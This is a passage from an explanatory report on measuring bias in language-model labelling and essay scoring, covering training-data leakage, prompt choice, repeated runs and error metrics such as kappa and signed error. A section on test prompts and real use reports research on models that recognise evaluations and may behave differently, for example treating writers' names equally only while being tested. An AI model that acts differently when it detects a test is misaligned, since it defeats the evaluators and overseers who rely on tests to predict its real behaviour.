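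expected loss in the sample − loss in the target population = average of (qᵣ(tᵣ | sampled) / qᵣ(tᵣ) − 1) × ℓᵣ.

The average on the right is taken over the target population, the items that the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. The denominator qᵣ(tᵣ) is the probability that an item in this population has the given training status, and the numerator is the same probability for an item in the evaluator's sample. The ratio is above 1 for training items if they make up a larger share of the sample than of the population.

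Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model errs on a collection of 10,000 exam questions, 1,000 of which were in the model's training data. The evaluator downloads a popular subset in which questions from the training data are heavily overrepresented.

| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the collection | 10% | 90% |
| Share of the downloaded subset | 60% | 40% |
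| Model's error rate | 5% | 30% |
| Ratio minus 1 | +5 | −0.56 |

The model's error rate is 27.5 percent on the whole collection but 15 percent on the subset. The formula gives this difference of 12.5 percentage points, since 0.1 × 5 × 0.05 − 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.30 is about −0.125.

Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted-variable bias, which arises when a study leaves out something related to both of the quantities it compares. A study of coffee and heart disease has this bias if coffee drinkers smoke more and nobody recorded smoking. Here the missing variable is whether an item was in the training data, which is related both to the item's chance of selection and to the model's error on it. Overlap therefore causes no distortion if the sample contains training items in the right proportion, or if the model is just as wrong on them as on the others.

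The algebra also works with signed errors in place of losses, so leakage can hide a systematic bias. Suppose a model scores every new essay one point too high but returns the correct score for essays whose published scores it has memorised. If it has memorised 90 percent of the reference sample, its mean signed error on that sample will be only +0.1.

Leakage can also create a false disparity. Suppose a model scores new essays 1.0 point too high for both native speakers and second-language writers, but gives memorised essays their reference scores. If it has memorised 60 percent of the native speakers' essays and 10 percent of the second-language writers' essays, the mean signed errors will be +0.4 and +0.9, and the model will seem to favour second-language writers by half a point. Leakage can hide a real disparity too. If the model scores new essays 0.5 points too high for native speakers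 and 1.0 point too high for second-language writers, and it has memorised half of the second group's essays and none of the first's, both groups will have a mean signed error of +0.5.

### Completing bills and headlines from memory

To test whether leakage affects data that economists use, Ludwig and colleagues sampled 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress from 1973 to 2016. They asked GPT-4o to predict from the description alone whether each bill had passed the House of Representatives or the Senate. It was right 91.2 percent of the time for the House and 92.5 percent for the Senate, which they attribute to leakage.

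The accuracy figures are poor evidence that GPT-4o remembered the bills' outcomes. Only 7.4 percent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 percent the Senate, so a program that always predicted failure would have been right 92.6 percent of the time for the House and 94.0 percent for the Senate. GPT-4o did slightly worse, which means most of the bills it expected to pass had failed. It might still have remembered some outcomes, but we can't tell from its overall accuracy.

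A second test gives better evidence. The model saw the first half of each description and had to write the rest, and it reproduced 344 of the 10,000 descriptions exactly. When the researchers told it to disregard anything it knew from after the bill's introduction, it still reproduced 330, so such an instruction evidently doesn't remove memorised text.

They repeated the test on 10,000 financial headlines from 2019. GPT-4o completed 60 exactly, and 73 when told to ignore later information. The increase may be due to chance.

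An exact match is strong evidence of memorisation when the ending is long and unusual, but bill descriptions are formulaic. After "A bill to revise the boundary of Crater Lake", a well-informed model could guess "National Park in the State of Oregon". Running the same test on bills newer than the model would show how many exact matches guesswork produces. The test can also undercount, since a model can benefit from having seen a text without being able to recite it. The researchers also found that the inexact completions were much closer in meaning to the originals than two random bills are to each other. This is weak evidence, because any sensible continuation stays on the subject of the first half.

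A model that can recite a bill's description also may not know what happened to the bill. The main danger for an evaluator of bias is that the model has seen the reference answers, and a completion test on the texts alone doesn't show whether it has. Ludwig and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Sarkar and Vafa (2024) that later events leak into predictions. When asked to predict companies' risks from conference calls held between September and November 2019, Llama 2 mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

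### Four ways to prevent leakage

Ludwig and colleagues describe four research designs that meet their condition. They support different conclusions.

| Reference sample | Why leakage does not distort the result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Documents newer than the model's published weights | The training data cannot contain them | New text of the same kind |
| Confidential documents | They were never available for training | The confidential documents in question |
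| Random sample from a known corpus | Selection has nothing to do with the training data | That corpus |
| The complete corpus | There is no wider population to generalise to | That corpus, descriptively |

Using newer documents is the best choice for an evaluator who wants to know how a model will treat future inputs, but it requires weights that can't change after publication. Ludwig and colleagues don't accept this approach for closed models such as the GPT and Claude families, because their developers don't disclose the training data and may continue to fine-tune the models, and because other researchers have questioned the stated cutoff dates. A pinned snapshot reduces the concern about fine-tuning, but the evaluator has to trust the provider. The age of the new documents is also worth checking, because an essay set published this year may contain essays that have been online for a decade.

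Confidential documents, such as a court's case notes, are useful only to the extent that there is evidence they were kept out of the model's training data. If even one copy is in a public dataset, the model could have been trained on it.

A random sample contains memorised items in roughly the same proportion as the corpus. In the example of the exam questions, it would give an error rate of about 27.5 percent, which is correct for the collection of 10,000, but the model would be wrong on 30 percent of newly written questions of the same difficulty. Similarly, a random sample of the Congressional bills gives a fair estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy on the historical collection, whatever it has memorised, but not of its accuracy on next year's bills. A disparity caused by memorisation is also real within the corpus but may vanish outside it.

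With the complete corpus, the evaluator can describe the model's errors on every item without sampling error. This is enough for someone who will use the model only to label old bills.

Evaluators can also cause leakage. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers may have exposed 263 benchmarks to OpenAI by entering them into its chat interface or API. The risk is greatest when the request also includes the reference answers, as it often does when a judge (a language model that grades outputs in place of a person) compares the outputs with them. Before sending anything, the evaluator should check whether the provider may train on it.

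### Testing for leakage

When none of these designs is possible, an evaluator can test the results for signs of leakage. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, used several such tests and concluded that leakage did not explain the accuracy of OpenAI's models at labelling. OpenAI supported the research, and two of the three researchers worked there.

In one test, a model read thousands of film reviews from the website Metacritic and estimated the score each reviewer had given. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was the same before and after June 2024, when the model's training data ended. This is good evidence that the model didn't rely on memorised scores to rank the reviews. It is weaker evidence about bias, because the correlation could be identical even if the model scored all the newer reviews ten points too low. To check for bias, an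 evaluator should compare each group's mean signed error before and after the cutoff.

A difference between the two periods doesn't prove leakage either, since newer reviews may be harder to score. A second model with a later cutoff can help tell which explanation is right. If its errors grow at the same date as the first model's, the reviews have probably changed, but if they grow only after its own cutoff, leakage is more likely.

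Asirvatham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on more than 1,000 labelling tasks. Small models can store fewer facts, so they should do much worse if success depends on memory. But the small gpt-5-mini was only slightly less accurate than gpt-5, and the even smaller gpt-5-nano beat the older and larger gpt-4o. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the overall accuracy, though averages across tasks can conceal leakage in one dataset or for one group of items. The newer models also had newer training data, which may have included more of the public datasets in the test.

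In their strongest test, they had a model use reports compiled from the web to rate how willing the residents of each US county were to borrow money. They then compared the ratings with county credit scores that researchers released only afterwards, so the model can't have memorised the scores. The ratings and scores were clearly related, but the test gives no signed error because they measure different things.

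These results are consistent with the bill experiment. A film review usually reveals what the reviewer thought, so a model can estimate the score from the text. A one-sentence description of a bill reveals little about whether it passed, so recalling the outcome from training data helps more. Leakage is therefore a bigger concern when the input contains little information about the answer.

A simple check for question answering is to ask the questions without the document that contains the answers. If the model gives more correct answers than guessing would produce, it knows some of them from somewhere else. *RepLiQA* (2024), a set of questions about documents that models had never seen, applied this check to its own data. A passing result applies only to the models tested, because once the dataset is public, developers can include it in the training data of later models.

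## Fixing the prompt and testing other prompts

To score an essay with a language model, an evaluator sends the model the essay and a prompt, the text that tells it what to do. The evaluator also chooses sampling settings, which control how the model picks each word, and needs a program to extract the score from the reply. The prompt, sampling settings, extraction program and model version make up the configuration. Comparing the scores with reference answers measures the errors of the whole configuration, so changing any part of it can change the result.

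Sampling settings such as temperature can change the bias as well as the random error. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. Suppose that for essays with a reference score of 3, a model assigns a probability of 55 percent to a score of 4 and 45 percent to a score of 3. At temperature 0 it always answers 4, so its mean signed error is +1. If it samples each score with its assigned probability, the mean signed error is +0.55.

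The program that reads the replies can create a disparity on its own. A program that takes the last number in each reply reads "Score: 4" correctly but turns "4 out of 6" into a 6. Suppose every essay deserves a 4 and the model gives it a 4, but writes "4 out of 6" for 5 percent of native speakers' essays and 25 percent of second-language writers' essays. The mean signed error will be +0.1 for native speakers and +0.5 for second-language writers, and a school that used this program would hand out wrong marks even though the model scored every essay correctly. An evaluator who keeps the raw replies can find the fault quickly by reading the ones behind the largest errors.

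Throwing away unreadable replies is also risky. If a model often refuses to label comments about one religion, its errors for that religion will be measured only on the comments it did label.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) suggests that much of the instability blamed on prompts comes from how outputs are scored. It tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Some common scoring methods accept only one exact wording of an answer, or compare the probabilities of the answer options without reading a reply. These methods often rejected correct answers. When a judge graded the replies instead, scores varied much less between prompts and the ranking of the models became more consistent. But a judge also has biases, so steadier scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

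The configuration must be the same for every group. If the prompt for second-language writers includes a reminder to ignore spelling, any gap between the groups mixes the effects of the reminder and the writing. Some real systems do use different prompts, for example a Spanish one for Spanish essays. Testing such a system as it is measures the disparity pupils experience, but finding the cause requires running both prompts on both sets of essays.

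### One prompt or many

An evaluator may want to know whether one configuration is biased, or whether the model is biased across all the prompts a reasonable person might write. The answers can differ. In this invented example, one model scores the same essays with four prompts, and a school plans to use prompt A.

| Prompt | Mean signed error, native speakers | Mean signed error, second-language writers | Gap |
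|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| B | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| C | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| D | +0.5 | +0.2 | 0.3 |

The school has found no disparity in the configuration it will use, but it should repeat the test if anyone edits the prompt. A supplier who tested only prompt A would be wrong to advertise that the model treats both groups alike.

Testing a single configuration is simple if the evaluator wrote the prompt without looking at any reference answers. The evaluator fixes the prompt, settings and output processing, runs this configuration on the reference sample, and reports the errors.

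People usually improve a prompt by checking it against reference answers, and the same answers can then no longer give a fair measure of its bias. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 essays. Every prompt has a true mean signed error of +0.3, and the errors on individual essays have a standard deviation of 1. If the chance errors were independent, the lowest of the 20 measured means would be about +0.04 by chance, and the evaluator would think the problem was solved. In practice the distortion is smaller, because the prompts score the same essays and their chance errors are correlated, but the chosen prompt will still tend to look less biased than it is.

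The remedy is to divide the reference sample before starting. With 300 essays, the evaluator might use 100 to develop the prompt and hold out the other 200 for a single final test. Any worked examples in the prompt must come from the first 100. If the evaluator edits the prompt again after the final test, they need new essays for the next one.

Ludwig and colleagues recommend using reference answers to pick the model and prompt with the smallest estimated bias. This is sensible, but the estimated bias of the chosen combination will tend to be too small, and measuring it again on held-out reference answers shows by how much. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes its results for the best prompt on each task as an optimistic upper bound on what careful prompt writing could achieve.

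To learn whether a model is biased across prompts, the evaluator needs to write a varied set of prompts before seeing any results. Every prompt should use the same definition of the property being measured. Replacing "toxic" with "offensive", for example, changes the property. The evaluator runs all the prompts on the same items and reports the full range of signed errors and gaps. Adding more items doesn't make up for having too few prompts. Twenty light paraphrases of one prompt are also a weak test, because they share its assumptions.

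### Headlines and bills

Ludwig and colleagues tested how much such choices matter for research in finance and politics. In the first experiment, five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini, labelled financial headlines from 2019 as positive, negative or neutral news for the company concerned. Of the nine prompts used, two were basic versions that differed only in the reply format, four gave the model a role, such as a finance expert, and three added an instruction, such as to think step by step.

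For each combination of model and prompt, the researchers then estimated how the labels related to the company's stock returns over the following days. The table gives the spread of the estimated coefficients.

| Label and period | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 1 day | −2.48 | −0.22 | 0.08 |
| Positive, 5 days | −1.79 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Positive, 10 days | −1.58 | 0.64 | 1.19 |
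| Negative, 1 day | 0.09 | 0.86 | 3.47 |
| Negative, 5 days | −0.20 | 1.08 | 2.33 |
| Negative, 10 days | −0.13 | 1.16 | 2.51 |

In five of the six rows, the 5th and 95th percentiles have opposite signs. Statistical significance also depended on the combination, so two careful researchers could have published opposite findings from the same headlines.

Some of this spread may come from the models' ratings of the magnitude of each piece of news rather than from their labels. The regression allowed a label's effect to depend on the magnitude rating, so the coefficients in the table describe news of zero magnitude. This may be why "positive" news can seem to go with lower returns. A prompt could shift the coefficients by changing only the magnitude ratings.

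The second experiment used 10,000 bills from the US Congress, four models and a similar range of prompts, some with worked examples. The models labelled each bill's policy area, and the researchers related the labels to the sponsor's party, the sponsor's ideology and the chamber where the bill began. Depending on the model and prompt, bills from Democrats were between 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points more likely to be labelled as health bills (again from the 5th to the 95th percentile). For bills about government operations, the difference ranged from −1.4 to +0.3 points.

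The estimates for bills are steadier than those for headlines, although Ludwig and colleagues call them "remarkably different". Of the 15 relationships they report, only the one between government operations and party has percentiles with opposite signs, though two others reach zero at one end. This may be because policy area is probably easier to define than good news, and because stock returns are very noisy. Both experiments varied the model and the prompt together, so the spread is wider than an evaluator with a fixed model should expect.

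When different combinations of model and prompt give conflicting results, some of them must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. They can also all agree and still be wrong. Ludwig and colleagues ask what anyone would learn if 60 percent of the combinations gave a positive relationship and 40 percent a negative one. A majority vote wouldn't settle it, because the combinations are far from independent. One model's outputs under different prompts are correlated, and different models learn from overlapping data. The 60 percent would also depend on which prompts the researchers chose. An evaluator needs reference answers to tell whether the 40 percent were closer to the truth.

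### Thirteen million labels

Baumann and colleagues studied the same problem on a larger scale and with reference answers. They use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions, intended or not, that result from the choice of configuration.

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including hate speech in tweets, fake news and the political leaning of party manifestos. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. About a third of the prompts were paraphrases that another language model wrote and the researchers checked. The rest came from earlier studies or from the original instructions to human annotators.

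The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with the labels from each configuration. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels did not, showed none where the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

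| Source of the labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The first percentage applies to hypotheses where the human labels show no difference, and the next two apply to hypotheses where they show one. The overall risk weights both kinds of hypothesis equally. It was about 31 percent for the strongest models tested and about 50 percent for the smallest, whose labels were hardly better than random ones by this measure. The risk also varied by task, from about 5 percent for detecting humour to more than 65 percent for some models on political ideology.

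The figures in the first column are the most relevant to a study of bias. Random labels seldom create a difference between groups, because their errors don't depend on the group. GPT-4o's labels created one more than three times as often, which suggests that many of its errors depended on some feature of the texts.

The risk figures still overstate how often the labels clearly distorted a result. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the two estimates may be nearly equal. Baumann and colleagues therefore also tested whether the estimates differed. For GPT-4o, the estimates differed detectably in only 45 percent of the cases where its labels produced a false difference. In the other cases the labels may still have been biased, but the test could not detect it. When GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion,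 the estimate was still detectably off in 28 percent of cases.

Two features of the design limit how far the figures apply elsewhere. The researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so they did not test the models on the most ambiguous ones. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models had lower risks, so current ones may do better, although the gains were shrinking. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk of the Llama models only from 36.6 to 31.6 percent.

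### How prompts can matter so little and so much

In this study, prompt choices accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variance in the risk of a wrong conclusion. Yet for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false difference.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose ten prompts each produce false differences for 10 of 100 hypotheses, with no overlap between prompts. All ten prompts are equally risky, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in risk. But someone who tries all ten and reports only the most convenient result can produce a false difference for any of the 100 hypotheses.

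Baumann and colleagues define risk as the probability of a wrong conclusion when a researcher picks a reasonable configuration at random. A wrong conclusion is feasible if at least one reasonable configuration leads to it. On average, their configurations produced a false difference for about 29 percent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. At that rate, nine independent configurations would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one false difference. The actual configurations were not independent, but there were usually dozens per task.

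The figure of less than 1 percent also has a narrow scope, covering only whether a prompt contained worked examples and whether it was detailed or short, not its exact wording. The analysis held the accuracy of the labels constant, so the figure excludes any reduction in risk that a better prompt achieved by making the labels more accurate. This matters because the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 percentage points on the accuracy measure, on average. All the predictors together explained only about 15 percent of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong.

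The same limits apply to the advice Baumann and colleagues draw from the analysis, which is to use detailed prompts with worked examples. With accuracy held constant, worked examples lowered the risk by 0.3 percentage points, but short prompts had a risk 0.2 points lower than detailed ones. Both effects are too small to guide the choice of prompt.

The 94.4 percent figure comes from choosing among all 18 models as well as the prompts, so it doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone. With only the seven strongest models, it fell to 69.7 percent. It fell further, to 59.0 percent, when two prompts for the same strong model both had to give the false result, so requiring prompts to agree helps, but less than one might hope.

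An evaluator who fixes one prompt in advance still runs the ordinary risk of a wrong conclusion, which averaged about one in three for the strongest models but was far higher on some tasks and far lower on others. Readers of a published result also face the risk that other attempts went unreported. A company that wants its model to look fair could try prompts until the gap between two groups disappeared, and every step of the published test would look sound. Baumann and colleagues recommend publicly registering the models, prompts and settings before the analysis, then reporting the results of every configuration.

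Earlier work on prompts mostly measured accuracy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking. It also reports a 45-percentage-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested prompt variations on 120 tasks with five models and found that some kinds of rewording, such as changing word forms, could noticeably improve results.

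Larger models' outputs may vary less when the prompt changes. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study that found this. Baumann and colleagues saw the same pattern, but in the Llama 2 family the largest model varied slightly more than the smallest.

Two prompts can be equally accurate while their errors lean in opposite directions, so stable accuracy across prompts is not enough for a study of bias. Prompts can also shift the marks models give essays, as the next section describes.

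### Running the same prompt more than once

Even a fixed prompt can give different outputs on different runs. Ludwig and colleagues point out that some randomness is unavoidable with many reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, because they don't let users set the temperature. Baumann and colleagues used temperature 0 throughout, so their risk figures leave out the effect of random sampling.

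Repeating the runs reduces this randomness, but only this. Let s be the standard deviation of the errors between essays, r the standard deviation between runs on the same essay, n the number of essays and k the number of runs per essay. If the essays are a random sample and the runs are independent, then

variance of the mean signed error = s²/n + r²/(nk).

If s = 1 and r = 0.5, the standard error (the square root of this variance) is 0.112 with 100 essays and one run each. Ten runs per essay reduce it only to 0.101, whereas 200 essays with one run each reduce it to 0.079. Adding essays therefore reduces the error more than adding runs, but it requires more reference answers.

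A few repeated runs are still worthwhile because they show how much of a pupil's mark depends on luck. If a model scores an essay one point too high in all ten runs, its error on that essay is stable. If its error varies from −1 to +1 between runs, it may have no bias on average, but a pupil could gain two points by resubmitting the same essay.

Combining several runs into one answer creates a new configuration, which may be more biased than a single run. If a model labels a harmless comment toxic in 60 percent of runs, a majority vote over five independent runs will label it toxic 68 percent of the time. If the real system will run once per comment, the evaluator should average the errors of the individual runs. Reporting only the best of several runs distorts the result in the same way as reporting only the best of several prompts.

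### Test prompts and real use

Teachers who mark essays with a language model may write their own prompts, paste in thirty essays at once or carry on from an unrelated conversation. A test that sends one essay at a time with a polished prompt could miss errors that arise only under those conditions, such as marking later essays too harshly after a very good one. If a marking tool has a built-in prompt, the test should use that prompt and any hidden instructions the tool adds. If users write their own, a sample of real prompts, collected with permission, is better than paraphrases.

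The evaluator can then weight the prompts by how often people use them. If 80 percent of teachers used prompt A from the earlier table and 20 percent used prompt C, the weighted average gap would be 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, compared with 0.3 for an unweighted average of the four prompts. Baumann and colleagues weighted all configurations equally to avoid guessing which ones researchers prefer.

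A model may also act differently because it recognises that it is in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research in which leading models, when asked, could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. In experiments, strengthening or weakening this awareness inside models changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another experiment, adding remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions. But in a 2026 experiment with open-weight reasoning models, such remarks had at most small effects on the models' answers.

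Most of this evidence concerns safety, and how far it applies to marking essays or labelling comments is uncertain. An ordinary essay contains little to indicate a test. The risk seems greater when an evaluator sends pairs of essays that differ only in the writer's name, because this is a well-known way to look for discrimination. A model that recognised the pattern might treat the names equally during the test and unequally afterwards. It is weak reassurance if the model's reasoning does not mention a test, since the same review cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may change their behaviour without any such mention.

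The evaluator can make the test harder to recognise by mixing the reference items into real requests, in the same format, and keeping the two versions of an essay far apart. The evaluator can also send a random half of the items as real users would send them and the other half in the test format. If the signed errors of the two halves differ by more than chance would explain, the bias measured with the test prompt is a poor guide to the bias in real use. The evaluator still can't be sure that the model recognised the test, because the wording differed too.

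## Measuring the direction and pattern of errors

After running the fixed configuration on the reference sample, the evaluator has a list of pairs, each with an output m and a reference answer r. Summarising this list in a single number loses information. In the following invented example, three models score the same ten essays on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Reference score | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
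|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Model D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Model E | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Model C scores every essay one point too high. Model D gives only 3s and 4s. Model E scores essays too high as often as too low.

| Measure | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
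| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Spread of outputs ÷ spread of references | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure in essay scoring, is nearly the same for all three models. But subtracting a point from every score would make model C perfectly accurate and the other two less accurate.

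### Measures for scores

The mean signed error over n essays is

mean signed error = (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − rᵢ).

The mean signed error reveals a constant bias such as model C's. For model D it is zero, because the model overrates the two weakest essays by as much as it underrates the two strongest.

The mean absolute error drops the signs:

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |mᵢ − rᵢ|.

On its own it gives no direction. Together, the two measures show how much of the error points each way:

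upward part = (mean absolute error + mean signed error) / 2,

downward part = (mean absolute error − mean signed error) / 2.

For model D, the upward and downward parts are both 0.2. For model C, the upward part is 1.0 and the downward part is zero, so all of its errors are upward.

Some studies also report the root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight. Its square equals the square of the mean signed error plus the variance of the errors, so it can be split into a constant offset and the variation around it. When questions have different maximum marks, *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) also divides each absolute error by the question's maximum mark, so that losing one mark out of two counts for more than losing one out of ten.

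Exact agreement is the share of outputs that equal the reference answer. It is a poor guide to bias, since model C scores 0 percent even though its errors are the easiest of the three models' to correct. Many studies also report the share of outputs within one point of the reference, which can be high even when the scorer ignores the essay. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection of essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. The models came within one point of the human score on 82 to 95 percent of the essays. A program that always answered 3 would have come within one point on 85 percent.

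Correlation measures how closely the outputs follow a straight line when plotted against the references, so adding a constant to every output doesn't change it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared twelve models on 977 Brazilian practice essays scored from 0 to 1000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points, yet every model's correlation with the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing between these models by correlation could therefore have missed a large difference in the average score.

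Quadratic weighted kappa compares the squared errors with those that would arise if someone shuffled the outputs among the essays:

κ = 1 − (average of (mᵢ − rᵢ)² over the actual pairs) / (average of (mᵢ − rⱼ)² over all possible pairs).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling would give. Warrens (2014), in *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen’s Weighted Kappa*, sets out an equivalent formula that shows what goes into it. For large samples it is

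κ = 2ρ sₘ sᵣ / (sₘ² + sᵣ² + (m̄ − r̄)²),

where ρ is the correlation, sₘ and sᵣ are the standard deviations of the outputs and the references, and m̄ − r̄ is the mean signed error. An offset, a difference in spread and a poor ordering of the essays all lower kappa, and from its value alone an evaluator can't tell which is responsible.

*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows a common convention that treats a kappa from 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate agreement and one from 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial. Rangel and Davalos cite a threshold of 0.70 for operational use. These cut-offs need care because kappa also depends on the mix of essays. If the evaluator drops the four essays with reference scores of 2 and 5, model C's kappa falls from 0.68 to 0.33, although the model still makes the same error on every essay.

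Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that errors in the human scores also limit the kappa a model can reach, and that agreement between two human raters can understate this limit. Suppose two raters make independent random errors of equal size and agree with a kappa of 0.745, the published figure for ASAP 2.0. By Warrens's formula, a model that always returned the true score would reach a kappa of 2 × 0.745 / (1 + 0.745) = 0.85 against either rater.

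### Measures for labels

For yes-or-no labels, the mean signed error is the share of items that the model labels positive minus the share that the reference labels positive. This difference in prevalence equals the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives, all divided by the number of items. Statisticians also call it the bias index, according to *Kappa Variations*.

Studies of text labelling more often report F1, which is

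F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

False positives and false negatives enter this formula in the same way, so F1 gives no direction. The earlier example had 200 comments, of which 40 were toxic. Three classifiers could reach the same F1 on them:

| Toxic comments caught | Missed | Harmless comments flagged | F1 | Accuracy | Share labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
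| 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.75 | 90% | 20% |
| 36 | 4 | 20 | 0.75 | 88% | 28% |
| 24 | 16 | 0 | 0.75 | 92% | 12% |

The true share of toxic content in the sample is 20 percent, but a researcher using the most accurate classifier would report little more than half of that.

With three or more categories, a confusion matrix keeps the most information because it counts every combination of reference answer and output. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a version of the open-weight model Gemma to sort 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, into three bands. The rows below are the bands that the testing company ETS had assigned.

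| ETS band | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 766 | 562 | 2 |
| Medium | 268 | 5,579 | 721 |
| High | 0 | 1,134 | 3,068 |

The model placed 42 percent of the low essays in a higher band and 27 percent of the high essays in a lower one, which favours the weakest writers and penalises the strongest. It put 60 percent of all essays in the medium band, compared with 54 percent for ETS. This concentration of scores in the middle of the scale is called score compression. The mean signed error does not reveal it, because the upward and downward errors nearly cancel, giving a mean of −0.01 when each band counts as one point.

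### Plotting errors against the score level

Compression is easiest to find in a plot of the errors at different score levels. The standard version of this plot comes from a medical paper, Bland and Altman (1986), *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, which compared two meters for measuring how fast people can breathe out. For each of 17 people, the paper plotted the difference between the two meters' readings against the average of the two. The differences had a mean of −2.1 litres per minute and a standard deviation of 38.8. The "limits of agreement", the mean difference plus or minus about two standard deviations, should contain roughly 95 percent of the differences. They ran from −80 to +76, far too wide for the meters to replace each other in a clinic, even though the readings had a correlation of 0.94, which most researchers would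 have taken as proof of agreement.

The evaluator plots the signed error on the vertical axis and the average of output and reference on the horizontal axis. A flat band of points above zero indicates a constant offset, like model C's. If the points slope downwards, the model compresses the range of scores. If they fan out, its errors grow with the score.

Plotting errors against the reference score can produce a downward slope even when the model doesn't compress its scores. Model E's scores are exactly as spread out as the reference scores, but its mean signed error is +0.5 on essays with a reference score of 2 and −0.5 on those with a 5, which looks like compression. Grouping the same essays by the model's score reverses the pattern, with −0.5 at 2 and +0.5 at 5. Grouping them by the average of the two scores gives a mean error of zero at every level. Model D's errors still slope downwards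 when plotted against this average, from +1 to −1.

The false slope appears because an essay can land in the lowest group through bad luck with its human rater. Measured against that unlucky score, even a correct output looks too generous. In a later paper, Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, work out the size of the effect. If outputs and references have the same spread and correlation ρ, then

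correlation of error with reference = −√((1 − ρ)/2).

At ρ = 0.5, which is typical of the models in Sunkavalli's comparison, this gives −0.5, a strong slope without any real compression.

Krouwer (2008), in *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2*, disagrees with the advice to plot against the average when one method is a reference, and would put the reference values alone on the horizontal axis. The better choice depends on how much random error the reference contains. If ETS or a teacher always gave the true score, then model E would be overrating weak essays and underrating strong ones, and plotting against the average would hide this. If the reference scores are as noisy as the model's, the average is the safer choice. Ten pairs of scores are too few to show which situation applies.

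A second human rating can help show whether the slope in the model's errors is real. The evaluator groups the essays by the first rater's score and measures the model's errors against the second rater's. If the first rater scored an essay too low through bad luck or carelessness, the second is not especially likely to do the same, so the false slope disappears.

### How common compression is

Sunkavalli used this method. On the Brazilian essays, which had only one human score each, the models' scores averaged 62 points too high for the weakest fifth and 216 points too low for the strongest fifth. Those figures probably exaggerate the compression, for the reason just given. The check with a second rater used eleven models and four sets of essays from the older ASAP collection. All eleven models compressed the scores on two sets. A third set showed no compression, and on the fourth, which contained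 long narratives, the typical model stretched the scores.

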